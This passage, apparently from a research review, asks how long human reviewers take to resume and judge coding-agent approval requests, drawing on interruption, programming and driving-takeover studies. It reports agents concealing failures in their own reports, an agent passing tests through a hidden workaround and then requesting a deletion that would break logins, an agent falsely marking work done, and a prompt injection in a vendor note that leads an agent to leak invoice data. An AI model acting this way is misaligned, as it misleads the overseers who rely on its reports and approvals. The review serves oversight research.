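Interruptions are less disruptive at some points in a task than at others. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025), students judged digits in a fixed order of six steps. At each step, they decided whether a digit was odd or even, above or below five, or close to or far from five. A row of letters at the top of the screen listed the order, but students had to remember their place in it. Before the second, third or fourth step, the software sometimes interrupted them by making them sort letters into vowels and consonants for two or four seconds.

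The 42 students in the analysis took 1.86 seconds on the step after an interruption, compared with 1.31 seconds on the same step without one. They also did the wrong step 7.3% of the time, up from 1.5%, but were no more likely to make a mistake within the right step. The interruption therefore affected their memory of where they were in the task but not their ability to judge digits.

An interruption added 0.64 seconds when it came before the third step, compared with 0.49 before the second and 0.52 before the fourth. Hirsch and colleagues think students remembered the six steps as two groups of three. Even without interruptions, students slowed down at the fourth step, as people often do when starting a new group. If so, an interruption before the third step would break up a group, while one before the fourth would fall between groups.

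This pattern is difficult to explain with the memory-for-goals model. In Hirsch and colleagues' extension of the model to fixed sequences, each completed step leaves another memory that competes with the latest one, so interruptions should become increasingly disruptive from the second step to the fourth. They suggest that having just completed a whole group may cue the next one.

The length of the interruption had no significant effect on the lag, which also counts, though only weakly, against the simple account that time away determines how long people take to return. The researchers compared two separate groups of about 20 students and had planned the sample to detect only large effects. On the video recorder curve, lengthening the interruption from two seconds to four would add just 0.13 seconds to the lag. The strong effects of the interrupting task and of when it arrives are better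 reasons to doubt that account.

In the login example, the timing result applies mostly to the bug report, because the notification can interrupt the developer at any point in it.

### After the first action

Recovery continues after the resumption lag ends. Altmann and Trafton timed the ten actions after each of 13,377 interruptions in the tank game. The first action took around four seconds, compared with about one second normally, and later actions got steadily faster. Over the whole recovery, an interruption added four to five seconds.

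About 60% of that lost time fell in the first action, based on the average values in their fitted model. Resumption lag, even with the normal time for an action subtracted, would therefore miss around 40% of it. A longer warning sped up only the first action.

A reviewer may take only one action on returning to a task, such as pressing "approve", which leaves no slow second or third action to measure. If recovery works as it does in the tank game, the reviewer also makes that decision when they have recalled the least about the task.

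### The lags side by side

The table gives average times for the first action after an interruption. The Tower of London times cover a complete move, which takes two clicks, so they are longer than the video recorder times even without an interruption. Each sample size is the number of people whose lags were analysed, where the paper reports it.

| Experiment | People | Interruption | Lag (seconds) | Without interruption (seconds) |
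|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues (2004), video recorder | 12 | Blank screen for 0.25, 1 or 5 s | 0.97; 0.97; 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Monk and colleagues (2008), first experiment | 12 | Tracking for 3 to 13 s | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Second experiment | 11 | Tracking for 3 to 58 s | 1.24 rising to 1.80 (fitted curve) | Not measured |
| Third experiment | 36 | Blank screen, tracking or letters for 3 to 13 s | 1.32; 1.61; 1.79 | Not measured |
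| Hodgetts and Jones (2006), Tower of London | 20 | Mood checklists for 6 or 18 s | 4.9; 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Same puzzle | 21 | Mood checklist or logic question, about 5 s | 4.1; 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Same puzzle from memory | 27 | Nothing, easy sums or a hard sum for 9 s | 2.8; 5.2; 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Hodgetts and Jones (2006), warning | 21 | Checklist in full screen, in a corner or after a 2-s pause | 6.7; 4.9; 4.8 | 3.5 |
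| Changed colours | 25 | Checklist, then disks unchanged or changed | 4.8; 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Changed colours, second group | 26 | Checklist, then no change, new peg colour or changed disks | 5.7; 5.7; 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Altmann and Trafton (2004), tank game | 96 | Radar task for 30 to 45 s | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Altmann and Trafton (2007), tank game | 375 | Radar task for 30 to 45 s | About 4 | About 1 |
| Hirsch and colleagues (2025), digit sequence | 42 | Sorting letters for 2 or 4 s | 1.86 | 1.31 |

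Resumption lags differ more between tasks than between most conditions within a task. After up to a minute away, students resumed the video recorder task in under two seconds, but they had little to remember. The details of the show were on the card, and the software put the mouse cursor back where they had left it. In the tank game, the software moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated the window they had been using. In the Tower of London, students had to remember a plan.

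### Short gaps and people's own work

The longest gap in the table is 58 seconds, about as long as a coding agent's median turn, but the developer in the login example was away for 20 minutes. Extending the video recorder curve to 20 minutes gives a lag of only 2.4 seconds, though Monk and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions beyond one minute.

*Failures Due to Interruptions or Distractions* (Couffe and Michael, 2017) discusses a theory that the contents of working memory disappear completely within about 30 seconds once attention has moved elsewhere. A person would then have to reactivate everything about the task from long-term memory. If this is right, a curve that mostly covers shorter gaps may be a poor guide to longer ones. The paper notes that researchers had not tested the 30-second limit directly and calls for more work on it.

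The tasks were also simpler than judging an agent's request. The next step was a click or a key press, and the researchers usually knew which one was right. In the video recorder and digit experiments, the researchers left out returns where people took a wrong step. An approval log would include a reviewer's mistaken approvals, because it doesn't record which answers were right.

Participants had also done the earlier steps themselves. In their first experiment on cues, Hodgetts and Jones found that students spent 19 to 20 seconds planning a new puzzle but resumed an interrupted one in about six. They take this as a sign that students remembered their plan rather than working it out again. The comparison is rough, because the students planned all six moves at the start and had only three left after the interruption. Still, someone taking over a stranger's half-finished puzzle would have no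 plan to remember, so their first move would probably take closer to the planning time than to the resumption lag. A reviewer is in much the same position, because the agent took the earlier steps.

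## How long do programmers and office workers take to resume?

Programmers who return to their code after a break usually take several minutes to make their first edit, and some take more than half an hour. People in laboratory experiments resume in seconds, largely because researchers measure up to a different point, usually the first click on a screen that the software has just restored. In field studies, researchers may measure up to the first change to the code, the return to concentrated work, or any return to the task. Some of these times include debugging, planning or whole pieces of other work, but people often quote them as if they included only the effort of remembering.

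### Time to the first edit

Parnin and Rugaber (2009), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, expected programmers to need minutes rather than seconds to recover, so they measured edit lag, the time from returning to a programming task to making the first edit. They used activity recorded in 2005 by the code editors of 85 programmers. Of these, 73 were volunteers who used Eclipse, and 12 worked at one company and used Visual Studio. They counted activity after a break of 15 minutes or more as a new session. This gave 9,899 sessions, of which 5,175 lasted at least a minute and included an edit.

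Programmers made their first edit within a minute in 10% of these 5,175 sessions. In about 30%, they took more than half an hour. Parnin and Rugaber believe programmers in the longest sessions may have been debugging, which can take a lot of reading before anyone edits the code.

In the Visual Studio recordings, the 12 company programmers made their first edit without looking at any other part of the code in only 7.5% of 1,213 sessions. They visited seven places on average before editing, and in most sessions they started work somewhere other than where they had stopped. In 17% of sessions, they went back to the last method they had edited (a named block of code that does one job) before making an edit.

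Visual Studio users started editing sooner when they went back to the same method than when they looked around the code first. When they went back to the same method, they made their first edit within a minute in 35% of sessions and within five minutes in 57%, so the median edit lag was between one and five minutes. When they looked around first, they made their first edit within a minute in 16% of sessions, within five minutes in 41%, and within 15 minutes in 63%, so the median was between five and 15 minutes. Eclipse users took longer to start than Visual Studio users.

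Programmers also looked for reminders outside the code. The Eclipse users opened a list of tasks or bugs in 9% of sessions and a list of errors and warnings in another 9%, though some sessions may have included both. In three-quarters of these sessions, they took more than half an hour to make their first edit, which suggests that they were planning or fixing a fault rather than just remembering. They looked at past changes to the code before their first edit in only 4% of sessions. *The cost of interrupting someone analysed* (2013) quotes a summary of Parnin's research that describes comparing old and new code as a last resort for programmers who have lost their place. Some prefer to leave a deliberate error in unfinished code, so that it won't compile until they have finished that part.

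Edit lag is longer than rebuild time in many of these sessions. The recordings don't show whether a programmer was resuming an old task or starting a new one, so Parnin and Rugaber describe their figures as an upper bound in the worst case. Programmers may also have been working during a break in the recording, such as by searching for examples online. The 15-minute rule excludes short interruptions, so the results don't measure how long a programmer takes to resume after answering a two-minute question.

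### Notes and automatic reminders

DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes in several media to prepare for returning to a task. Parnin and Rugaber discuss earlier research which found that written notes help people recall what to do, but that people who write them remember less of the surrounding detail than those who make a mental note.

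DeLine and Parnin then ran a laboratory experiment in which programmers resumed interrupted tasks with notes alone or with one of two automatic records of their earlier activity. One record summarised the parts of the program they had worked on, and the other showed pieces of code in the order they had worked on them. Programmers with either record completed their tasks about twice as often as those with notes alone, and they strongly preferred the chronological record.

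This is good evidence that a record of past work helps people resume, although it measures success rather than time. The records could serve as retrieval cues because they showed the programmers their own activity. Most of an agent's log records work the reviewer didn't do, so it can't serve as a cue in the same way, and the benefit could be smaller or require more reading.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

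Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, said in an interview with Gallup that people took 23 minutes and 15 seconds to resume interrupted work. That time includes the work they did on other tasks, usually about two, before returning. Articles about interruptions often present the figure instead as the time people need to regain their focus. Jellyfish, a company that sells software for managing engineering teams, attributes the figure to Mark and adds that most of the lost time goes on mentally rebuilding the task.

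Mark's team followed 36 managers, analysts, developers, engineers and project leaders for three days, timing what they did to the second. People resumed 82% of interrupted work on the same day, and the average time to resume covers only those cases. A Poynter article on Mark's research (2005) gives a similar figure of 25 minutes "to return to that task".

In *No Task Left Behind*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) observed 24 people at an outsourcing company for more than 700 hours. An earlier study had found that people did not return to 41% of interrupted tasks straight away. Mark and colleagues wanted to know whether people returned to these tasks later in the day, and how much other work they did in the meantime. Their observers recorded when people stopped and started each piece of work, which shows when someone reopened a document but not when they remembered what they had been doing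 with it.

The 23 minutes are therefore an average gap, not a resumption lag or a rebuild time. The developer in the login example has already been away for 20 minutes when the notification arrives, so adding 23 minutes for the return would count time away as time lost. With ten checkpoints a day, this mistake would produce an estimate of almost four hours of lost time, even if the developer needed only a minute to understand each request.

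Mark did find signs that returning takes effort. She told Gallup that intervening tasks make it harder to get back into the original one, partly because new windows and papers have changed the person's surroundings. One worker in the study by Mark and colleagues sometimes repeated a test because he had forgotten what he was testing. Others described doing something else until they remembered their original task. These accounts show that people lose their place in ordinary office work, but not how many minutes they take to find it again.

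### Returning after an alert

Computer logs make it easier to separate the time spent on an interruption from the time spent getting back to work. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) recorded 27 people's computer use over two weeks, including the email and instant-message alerts they received. When an alert caused people to switch tasks, they spent about ten minutes on the switch on average, then took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused activity on the task they had left.

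The second period is closer to recovery time than Mark's 23 minutes, but it can include more than rebuild time. A log of windows and applications doesn't record whether someone was trying to remember the task or reading another message. If the developer in the login example checks email after answering the agent, the delay before returning to the bug report could be much longer than the time needed to remember it.

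People may also make up for an interruption by working faster. In an experiment reported in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that interrupted people finished their task faster than uninterrupted people, with no difference in quality. Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026) note in *Omo* that the interrupted people also experienced more stress and frustration and had to put in more effort to keep up.

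This result is consistent with the evidence for resumption lag, because someone can take several seconds to find their place and then hurry through the rest. Total task time can therefore hide the delay caused by an interruption. A reviewer could hurry by reading less of the agent's log. The experiment found no loss of quality, but its participants were not checking an agent's work for mistakes.

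A diary study by Czerwinski and colleagues seems to show the opposite. According to Parnin and Rugaber, it found that tasks resumed after an interruption took twice as long. But longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted, so the interruptions may not have caused all of the difference. The experiment is better evidence of what an interruption does, though the diary study is closer to how people work over a whole day.

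The reason for leaving a task may matter too. Shakeri Hossein Abad, Noaeen and colleagues (2018), in *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects*, analysed 4,910 recorded tasks of 17 professional developers. Voluntary switches were more disruptive than interruptions by others, although most of 132 surveyed developers believed the opposite. One possible explanation is that people often leave a task because they are tired or stuck, and return to the same difficulty. Developers who hand a task to an agent also leave voluntarily, but usually at a natural stopping point, so this finding may not apply to them.

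### Recovery times without a source

Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, state that developers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes in architecture and security work. They cite *Breaking the Flow* (2024), which they attribute to Meyer and colleagues. The paper with that title is by Ma, Huang and Leach (2024), and it supports neither range.

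Ma and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to write code for a game, answer questions about short programs, and review changes to a data structure. While they worked, messages appeared on the screen or someone came into the room. The researchers measured how long the students took to finish each task or problem, not how long they took to recover from an interruption. None of the tasks involved software architecture or security.

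Students took 164.5 seconds longer on the questions about short programs when they received either of two messages that appeared to come from the lead researcher. The paper gives the same estimate for both messages, but the accompanying statistics are inconsistent with each other, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The extra time may include reading and answering the message, because the researchers describe subtracting only the time for in-person interruptions.

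Interruptions also had their largest effect on the easiest problem, adding 230 seconds. They added 24 seconds to the hardest one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bui and Evangelopoulos describe the opposite pattern, in which harder work takes longer to recover. With 20 students and three problems, this study is too small to support a general rule in either direction.

The code review task is the closest to a reviewer's work, because students had to accept or reject seven proposed changes, five of which introduced new faults. Its results are hard to interpret. When an advertisement appeared on the screen, students who were also interrupted in person spent about 30 minutes less on the task than those who were not. The in-person interruption seems unlikely to have caused this difference. Only a few students received each combination of interruptions, so the comparison probably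 depends too much on who was in each group.

The figure of 10 to 15 minutes probably comes from *Programmer, Interrupted*, Parnin's popular account of his research in Game Developer. *Programmer, Interrupted* gives this as the time a programmer takes to start editing code after resuming work, without limiting it to bug fixes. Parnin and Rugaber also mention van Solingen's study of several software companies, in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover. So the lower range has some basis, but it is a rough summary of very different sessions. The popular article also says that programmers interrupted while editing a method resumed within a minute only 10% of the time. In the original paper, the 10% covers all sessions with an edit, and programmers who continued with their last method resumed within a minute 35% of the time.

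The source of the 30 to 60 minute figure is unclear. ShiftMag's *Do not Interrupt Developers, Study Says* credits *Breaking the Flow* with a similar claim, that developers need 30 to 45 minutes to recover their full context, but the paper doesn't contain that either. The nearest result is Parnin and Rugaber's finding that programmers took more than 30 minutes to make their first edit in about 30% of sessions. Parnin and Rugaber didn't know what kind of work the programmers were doing, so the finding can't support a figure for architecture or security. Bui and Evangelopoulos themselves warn that findings about interruptions in real-time work may not apply to messages from an agent.

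### From a programmer's return to a reviewer's

The table shows what each clock measured and what else the time could contain.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result | What else the time may include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parnin and Rugaber | Activity resumes after at least 15 minutes without any | First edit | Under 1 minute in 10% of sessions; over 30 minutes in about 30% | Planning, debugging or starting a new task |
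| Mark's interview with Gallup | Person leaves the task | Person returns to it | 23 minutes 15 seconds on average | All the work done in between |
| Iqbal and Horvitz | Person finishes the switch caused by an alert | Focused activity on the original task | 10 to 15 minutes on average | Further detours |
| Ma and colleagues | Student starts a problem | Student finishes it | 164.5 seconds longer with either of two messages | Reading and answering the message |

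The evidence suggests that programmers doing complex work usually take about one to 15 minutes to become productive again after an interruption. This range depends heavily on recordings of 12 programmers at one company, made more than 20 years ago. Some programmers resume in less than a minute, particularly when they continue in the same place. Times above 30 minutes are common in the recordings, but they probably include too much other work to count as time spent rebuilding context.

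A reviewer could be faster than this. A programmer making an edit has to decide what to change, find the right place and work out the new code. The developer in the login example only has to decide whether the agent may delete a table, and the request shows the command. If the log clearly shows that the agent has copied every record and that the command affects only a test database, the developer may need less than a minute. The reviewer may also have been away for only a few minutes, whereas every session in the recordings followed a pause of at least 15 minutes.

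But the programmers had usually worked on the code before, which may be one reason they so rarely looked at past changes. A reviewer who didn't write the code may have to depend on the record of those changes. In *Assistance or Disruption* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers worked alongside versions of an AI assistant, some of which could offer help or edit code unprompted. Some participants felt they understood the code less well as a result. They were present while the assistant worked, so a reviewer who was away for the whole run could understand even less.

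The two kinds of return also require different degrees of understanding. A programmer who makes an edit has at least found something to change, and a mistake may show up when the code fails to compile or a test fails. A careless approval may go unnoticed until the login records are gone. Hapuarachchi and Edwards propose a stricter measure for a study they have not yet run. They would count a return to an agent's task as correct only if the person can state the original goal, explain what has changed and give the agent a suitable next instruction. A reviewer who had to meet that standard before every approval could easily need as long as a programmer takes to make a first edit, or longer after a run with many changes.

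## What if the task has changed while the reviewer was away?

People often miss changes that happen while they are away from a task. In a simulation of naval air defence, people who returned to their screens after 30 seconds or two minutes missed up to 48% of the important changes. Most interruption experiments pause the task, so participants only have to remember it. An agent keeps working, so the reviewer's memory of the task is outdated as well as faded.

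If the task has changed, even a perfect memory of how things stood when the reviewer left doesn't describe the present. Besides recalling what has faded, the reviewer has to find out what is different and whether it matters. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, treat these as separate stages of recovery. A person first retrieves their goals and their place in the task. If the task kept moving, they then have to detect the changes, fit them into their picture of the situation and choose a response. A person can succeed at the first stage and still fail at the later ones.

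The stages are connected, because people who get no help from the display detect a change by comparing what they see with what they remember. St. John and Smallman argue that people store few details of a scene, so they often have little to compare with what they now see. On a map full of similar symbols, they may not even know which aircraft they were watching before.

According to St. John and Smallman, people can extract changes much more easily from written messages than from a map, although they still have to notice the messages, read them and work out what they mean. An agent's log is closer to a set of messages than to a map. The reviewer can skip most of the comparison but may have a lot to read, and an entry that names an edited file may not show what the edit will do.

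### Following a task that keeps moving

In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, Labonté and Vachon (2021) tested how well people resume a task that continues without them. Their 110 participants watched 12 slowly moving dots, five red and seven black, and tried to keep track of the red ones. After 15 to 25 seconds, the dots stopped and all turned black, and participants clicked on the five they thought had been red. In three-quarters of the trials, arithmetic problems covered the screen for 5, 15 or 30 seconds just before this final step, while the dots kept moving behind them.

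Participants took longer to make their first choice after longer interruptions. For a person with average scores on the study's other tests, the researchers' regression implies a lag of about 2.0 seconds without an interruption and 3.6 seconds after 30 seconds away. Accuracy also fell with each longer interruption. After 30 seconds, participants found an average of 2.53 of the five red dots, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing. The lag increased by less than two seconds after half a minute away, so measuring it alone would not reveal that participants had lost track of most of the dots.

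Participants also took a test of working memory, in which they remembered letters while doing sums, and a test of visual search, in which they looked for an F among similar letters. Those with better working memory found more of the red dots at every length of interruption, but they didn't resume faster. Those who were quicker at visual search resumed faster after interruptions of 15 and 30 seconds, but were no more accurate. Labonté and Vachon take this as a sign that memory of the old scene determines accuracy, while resumption time depends more on reconstruction, which here means examining the new scene.

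The evidence for this division is suggestive at best. It comes from differences between people, and the two test scores together explained only 7 to 8% of the variation in lag after the longer interruptions. Labonté and Vachon also expected working memory to matter less after a longer gap, because the remembered positions would be less useful, but this didn't happen. They suggest that the old positions remained a fair guide because the dots moved so slowly. In 30 seconds, a dot travelled 3 to 7.5 times its own width.

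Participants in this task also had little chance of succeeding by reconstruction alone. Once all the dots had turned black, nothing on the screen showed which ones had been red, so anyone who had forgotten the old scene could only guess. A reviewer with a complete log can look up what they have forgotten, so they should depend less on memory. But a reviewer can also forget what they asked the agent to do, while the participants could hardly forget that they were looking for red dots.

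### Noticing changes on a busy display

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) measured change detection more directly, using the air defence simulation. They asked 35 people to watch a map with about 50 aircraft and report significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft turning towards their ship or suddenly losing height. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while participants rated their workload. One or two significant changes happened during each short interruption, and five or six during each long one.

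People without an aid took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while they were watching and 23 seconds to report one that happened during an interruption, counting only the time the change was visible on the screen. These averages exclude changes they never reported. They missed 30% of changes even while watching, so the interruption added to a problem they already had.

Other groups had different aids. One group could replay the interrupted period at 20 times normal speed. They took 32 seconds to report a change from an interruption and found only half of these changes. They used the replay about 30 times per session, although there were only five interruptions. Another group saw red triangles on the aircraft that had changed. They missed few changes but made the most errors, because the triangles didn't show what had changed and the group often had to guess.

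The most effective aid was a table that listed the time of each change, the aircraft and a short description. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map. People with this table missed no changes. They took 10 seconds to report a change that happened during an interruption, compared with one second for a change that happened while they were watching. St. John and colleagues think the remaining delay arose mostly because people had several changes to report after each interruption.

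An agent's reviewer has rough equivalents of all three aids. Scrolling through the whole log is like watching the replay, and a list of edited files is like the red triangles. A short list of changes with links to the code would be closest to the table. The comparison favours this short list, but the groups had only about seven people each, and St. John and colleagues had developed the table themselves. Their software also had fixed rules for which changes were significant, and nobody can write such rules in advance for everything an agent might do to a program.

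If the agent chooses what to put on the list, it may leave out the change that matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. A reviewer who relies on a summary that omits the change is no better off than someone who didn't notice the change on the map.

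### When an accurate memory misleads

The login example shows how remembering a task accurately can lead a reviewer to a bad decision. Suppose that before leaving, the developer approved a plan for the agent to copy the login records into the new table, switch the login page over to it, and then delete the old table. The developer also checked that no other part of the application used the old table.

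During the 20-minute gap, the agent copies the records and switches the login page to the new table. Several tests fail because some of the oldest accounts store their passwords in a format that the new table can't hold. The agent gets the tests to pass by making the login page look up those accounts in the old table. It then asks for permission to delete the old table, which is the last step of the plan.

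The developer comes back and remembers the plan perfectly. They see that the agent has copied the records, the login page uses the new table, and the tests pass. Everything matches what they remember, so they approve the deletion, and the owners of the oldest accounts can no longer log in.

The developer correctly recalled the goal, the plan and the state of the application as it was 20 minutes earlier, and probably did so quickly. But they also relied on that memory to decide what to check, so they missed the one fact that mattered, which was that the login page still used the old table. A developer who had forgotten the plan would have had to read the changes to the login page, and might have noticed this.

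Retrieval cues can make this mistake easier. If the approval dialog displayed the original plan, the developer would remember it even faster and feel more confident about approving the last step. They instead need a warning that the login page still reads the old table for some accounts.

### Out of the loop

A person can stay at the screen and still not know what an automated system is doing. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who supervise automation are less able to take over when it fails, because they may be out of practice and may have lost situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next).

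In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task that was partly or fully automated by an expert system, an early form of decision-making software. When the system failed, people made decisions more slowly in the conditions where they had less situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it, though they also considered complacency, poor vigilance and changes in feedback.

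This is a reason to expect a slow return even from a reviewer who watched the agent for part of the run. Someone who watches an agent edit a file doesn't have to decide what to write, so they may remember less of it than if they had written it themselves. A reviewer who left didn't even see the edits made while they were away. However, the study dealt with failures of the automation, and an agent at a checkpoint may be working correctly and asking a routine question.

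Mitchell and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. They argue that an approver must track the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions at each decision, and that current interfaces don't support this. They recommend interfaces that help people regain situation awareness during and after a run. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how long a reviewer takes to catch up.

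### Taking back control of a car

Researchers have most often used driving to measure how people take back control from automation. In many experiments, a simulated car drives itself while the driver does something else, then signals the driver to take over. Takeover time runs from this signal, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In studies that compared drivers with and without a phone or other device in their hands, holding one added 1.33 seconds. Some of that time is spent putting the device down rather than understanding the road. Drivers were one second faster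 the second time they had to take over.

Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that averages also hide slow individuals, and that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Drivers in a Southampton University simulation took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*.

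Drivers need much longer to regain steady control than to touch the controls. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed 37 drivers in a motorway simulator. The automation switched off after six minutes in one condition, and after the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds in the other. In both conditions, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to hold a stable position in the lane. After about the first ten seconds, they steered more steadily if the handover had come at a fixed time.

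Becoming aware of the traffic takes time too. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the vehicles. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other vehicles' speeds relative to their own.

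| What the time measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, steering or button press | 2.72 seconds on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Knowing where the other vehicles are | 7 to 20 seconds | Department for Transport, on Lu and colleagues |
| Judging their relative speeds | 20 seconds or more | Department for Transport, on Lu and colleagues |
| Holding a stable position in the lane | About 35 to 40 seconds | Merat and colleagues |

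The Department for Transport report also describes a new simulator study in which 97 people read, played a game or did other activities while the car drove itself. The car then asked them to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. Participants with a mobile phone often kept using it even as they started to drive. Their takeover times were short, but the report warns that they may not have understood what they needed to do next. Participants also rarely checked their mirrors after the request. A reviewer who clicks "approve" two seconds after opening a session may likewise not have checked the situation or understood what to do next.

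However, the number of seconds doesn't apply to reviewing an agent. A driver can see most of what they need through the windscreen and hardly needs to know how the car got there. The reviewer in the login example needs to know about the agent's earlier change to the login page, because it determines whether the deletion is safe. Drivers also use the same controls and well-practised skills on every trip, while each agent task involves different code and different risks.

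Deadlines also weaken the comparison. Under current international rules for automated lane-keeping systems, a driver has ten seconds to respond before the car brings itself to a stop, while an agent at a checkpoint can wait overnight. Drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time available, so takeover times partly reflect how much time drivers had. A developer who approves a deletion also may not be able to undo it, whereas a driver who steers badly can correct it a moment later.

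Driving research suggests that people can act long before they understand a situation, so the time of their first action is a poor measure of whether they are ready to take responsibility for it. The size of this gap is unknown for reviewers.

### Getting back to the agent's work

Tools for working with agents solve some parts of this problem better than others. Hapuarachchi and Edwards distinguish three things a tool can preserve or help restore. Execution continuity means the agent's process keeps running when the user closes the window. Workspace recognition means finding the right piece of work again. Context recovery means working out the goal, the relevant change and a sensible next step.

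Some programs keep a terminal session alive in the background, and lists of running sessions help users find it again. Hapuarachchi and Edwards argue that current tools still leave users to remember what they asked for and check whether the agent did it. In their example, someone asks an agent to preserve line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF of a worksheet, then goes to a meeting. An hour later, the agent reports that it is done, but it has fixed only the preview. The user can find the session easily, but the status label wrongly says the work is complete. They have to remember that they also asked for the PDF and then look at the changed code.

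Here, remembering the goal lets the reviewer see what the agent left out, whereas in the login example, remembering the old state of the page keeps the reviewer from seeing what the agent added. A returning reviewer therefore needs to remember the original goal but work from the current state of the task.

Hapuarachchi and Edwards built Omo to give each piece of agent work a fixed place. One version uses rooms in Minecraft with live terminals on the walls, and the other puts similar rooms inside a code editor. They hope that returning to a familiar room will help people remember what they meant to do there. A room can't show what the agent changed, so the editor version links each desk to the changed code. They also found that a status label in their own system still read "working" after the agent had finished.

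A planned study would compare three ways of returning to the same work: a list of well-named sessions, a fixed two-dimensional layout and an Omo room. All three would lead to the same terminals, task descriptions, code changes and editor. Each participant would use all three, and some would have little or no programming experience. Participants would first get to know several small projects, then return to them after a short break and again the following day. By then, an agent would have asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected.

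The researchers would judge each return by the strict measure described earlier, which requires the participant to know the goal, the change and a suitable next instruction. They would record unsafe instructions separately. The developer in the login example would fail the strict measure because they could state the goal but not the change. A fast but uninformed reply would also not count as a successful return.

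The study has no results yet. Hapuarachchi and Edwards say they have no evidence that places help anyone other than the two of them. They also cite experiments in which walking through a doorway made people forget things, and returning to the original room didn't restore the memory. A familiar room could also make people feel they understand work they haven't checked.

The planned comparison could show which interface helps people most, but not how much of their difficulty comes from the change in the task and how much from forgetting, because it includes no case in which the agent did nothing while the person was away. Labonté and Vachon suggest a way to separate the two in their own task, by comparing interruptions in which the dots stop with ones in which they keep moving. The experiment with short and long logs described earlier would do something similar for reviewers.

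## How long does a reviewer spend at an agent's approval checkpoint?

In experiments, people typically took between 8 and 39 seconds to approve or reject a single agent action, and about four minutes or more to check the answer to a finished research task. These times cover reading and judging but not resumption lag, because none of the people timed had left a task and come back to it.

### Approving a single action

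*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the agent did earlier. In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and only the history shows that the report contains data the user wanted to hold back. The deletion in the login example is harmful in the same way, because the agent had earlier made the login page depend on the old table.

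Hossain and colleagues had 80 people each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. They assigned 20 people to each of four interfaces. The first was a prompt with only a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's steps.

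The fourth interface, which the researchers had designed, contained the same facts as the log but linked them. It highlighted the steps that mattered and showed their combined effect just above the buttons, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The reviewer still had to decide whether that effect broke the instructions.

| Interface | Median decision time | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score |
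|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| Exact details | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Chronological log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| Linked facts | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

People with more information took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests. They also approved fewer safe ones, so some may simply have become more suspicious, but approvals fell by about 6 percentage points for safe requests, compared with 31 for unsafe requests.

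The evidence that linking the facts helps is weaker. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that people with linked facts approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people with the log. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so linking may have made no difference. The five-second time saving is also uncertain, with an interval from almost nothing to 11 seconds. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

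The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the analysis was exploratory and not registered in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a reviewer would normally see, and approval fatigue could make people less careful when almost every request is harmless. Hossain and colleagues also don't define exactly when timing started and stopped.

### What the extra 22 seconds measure

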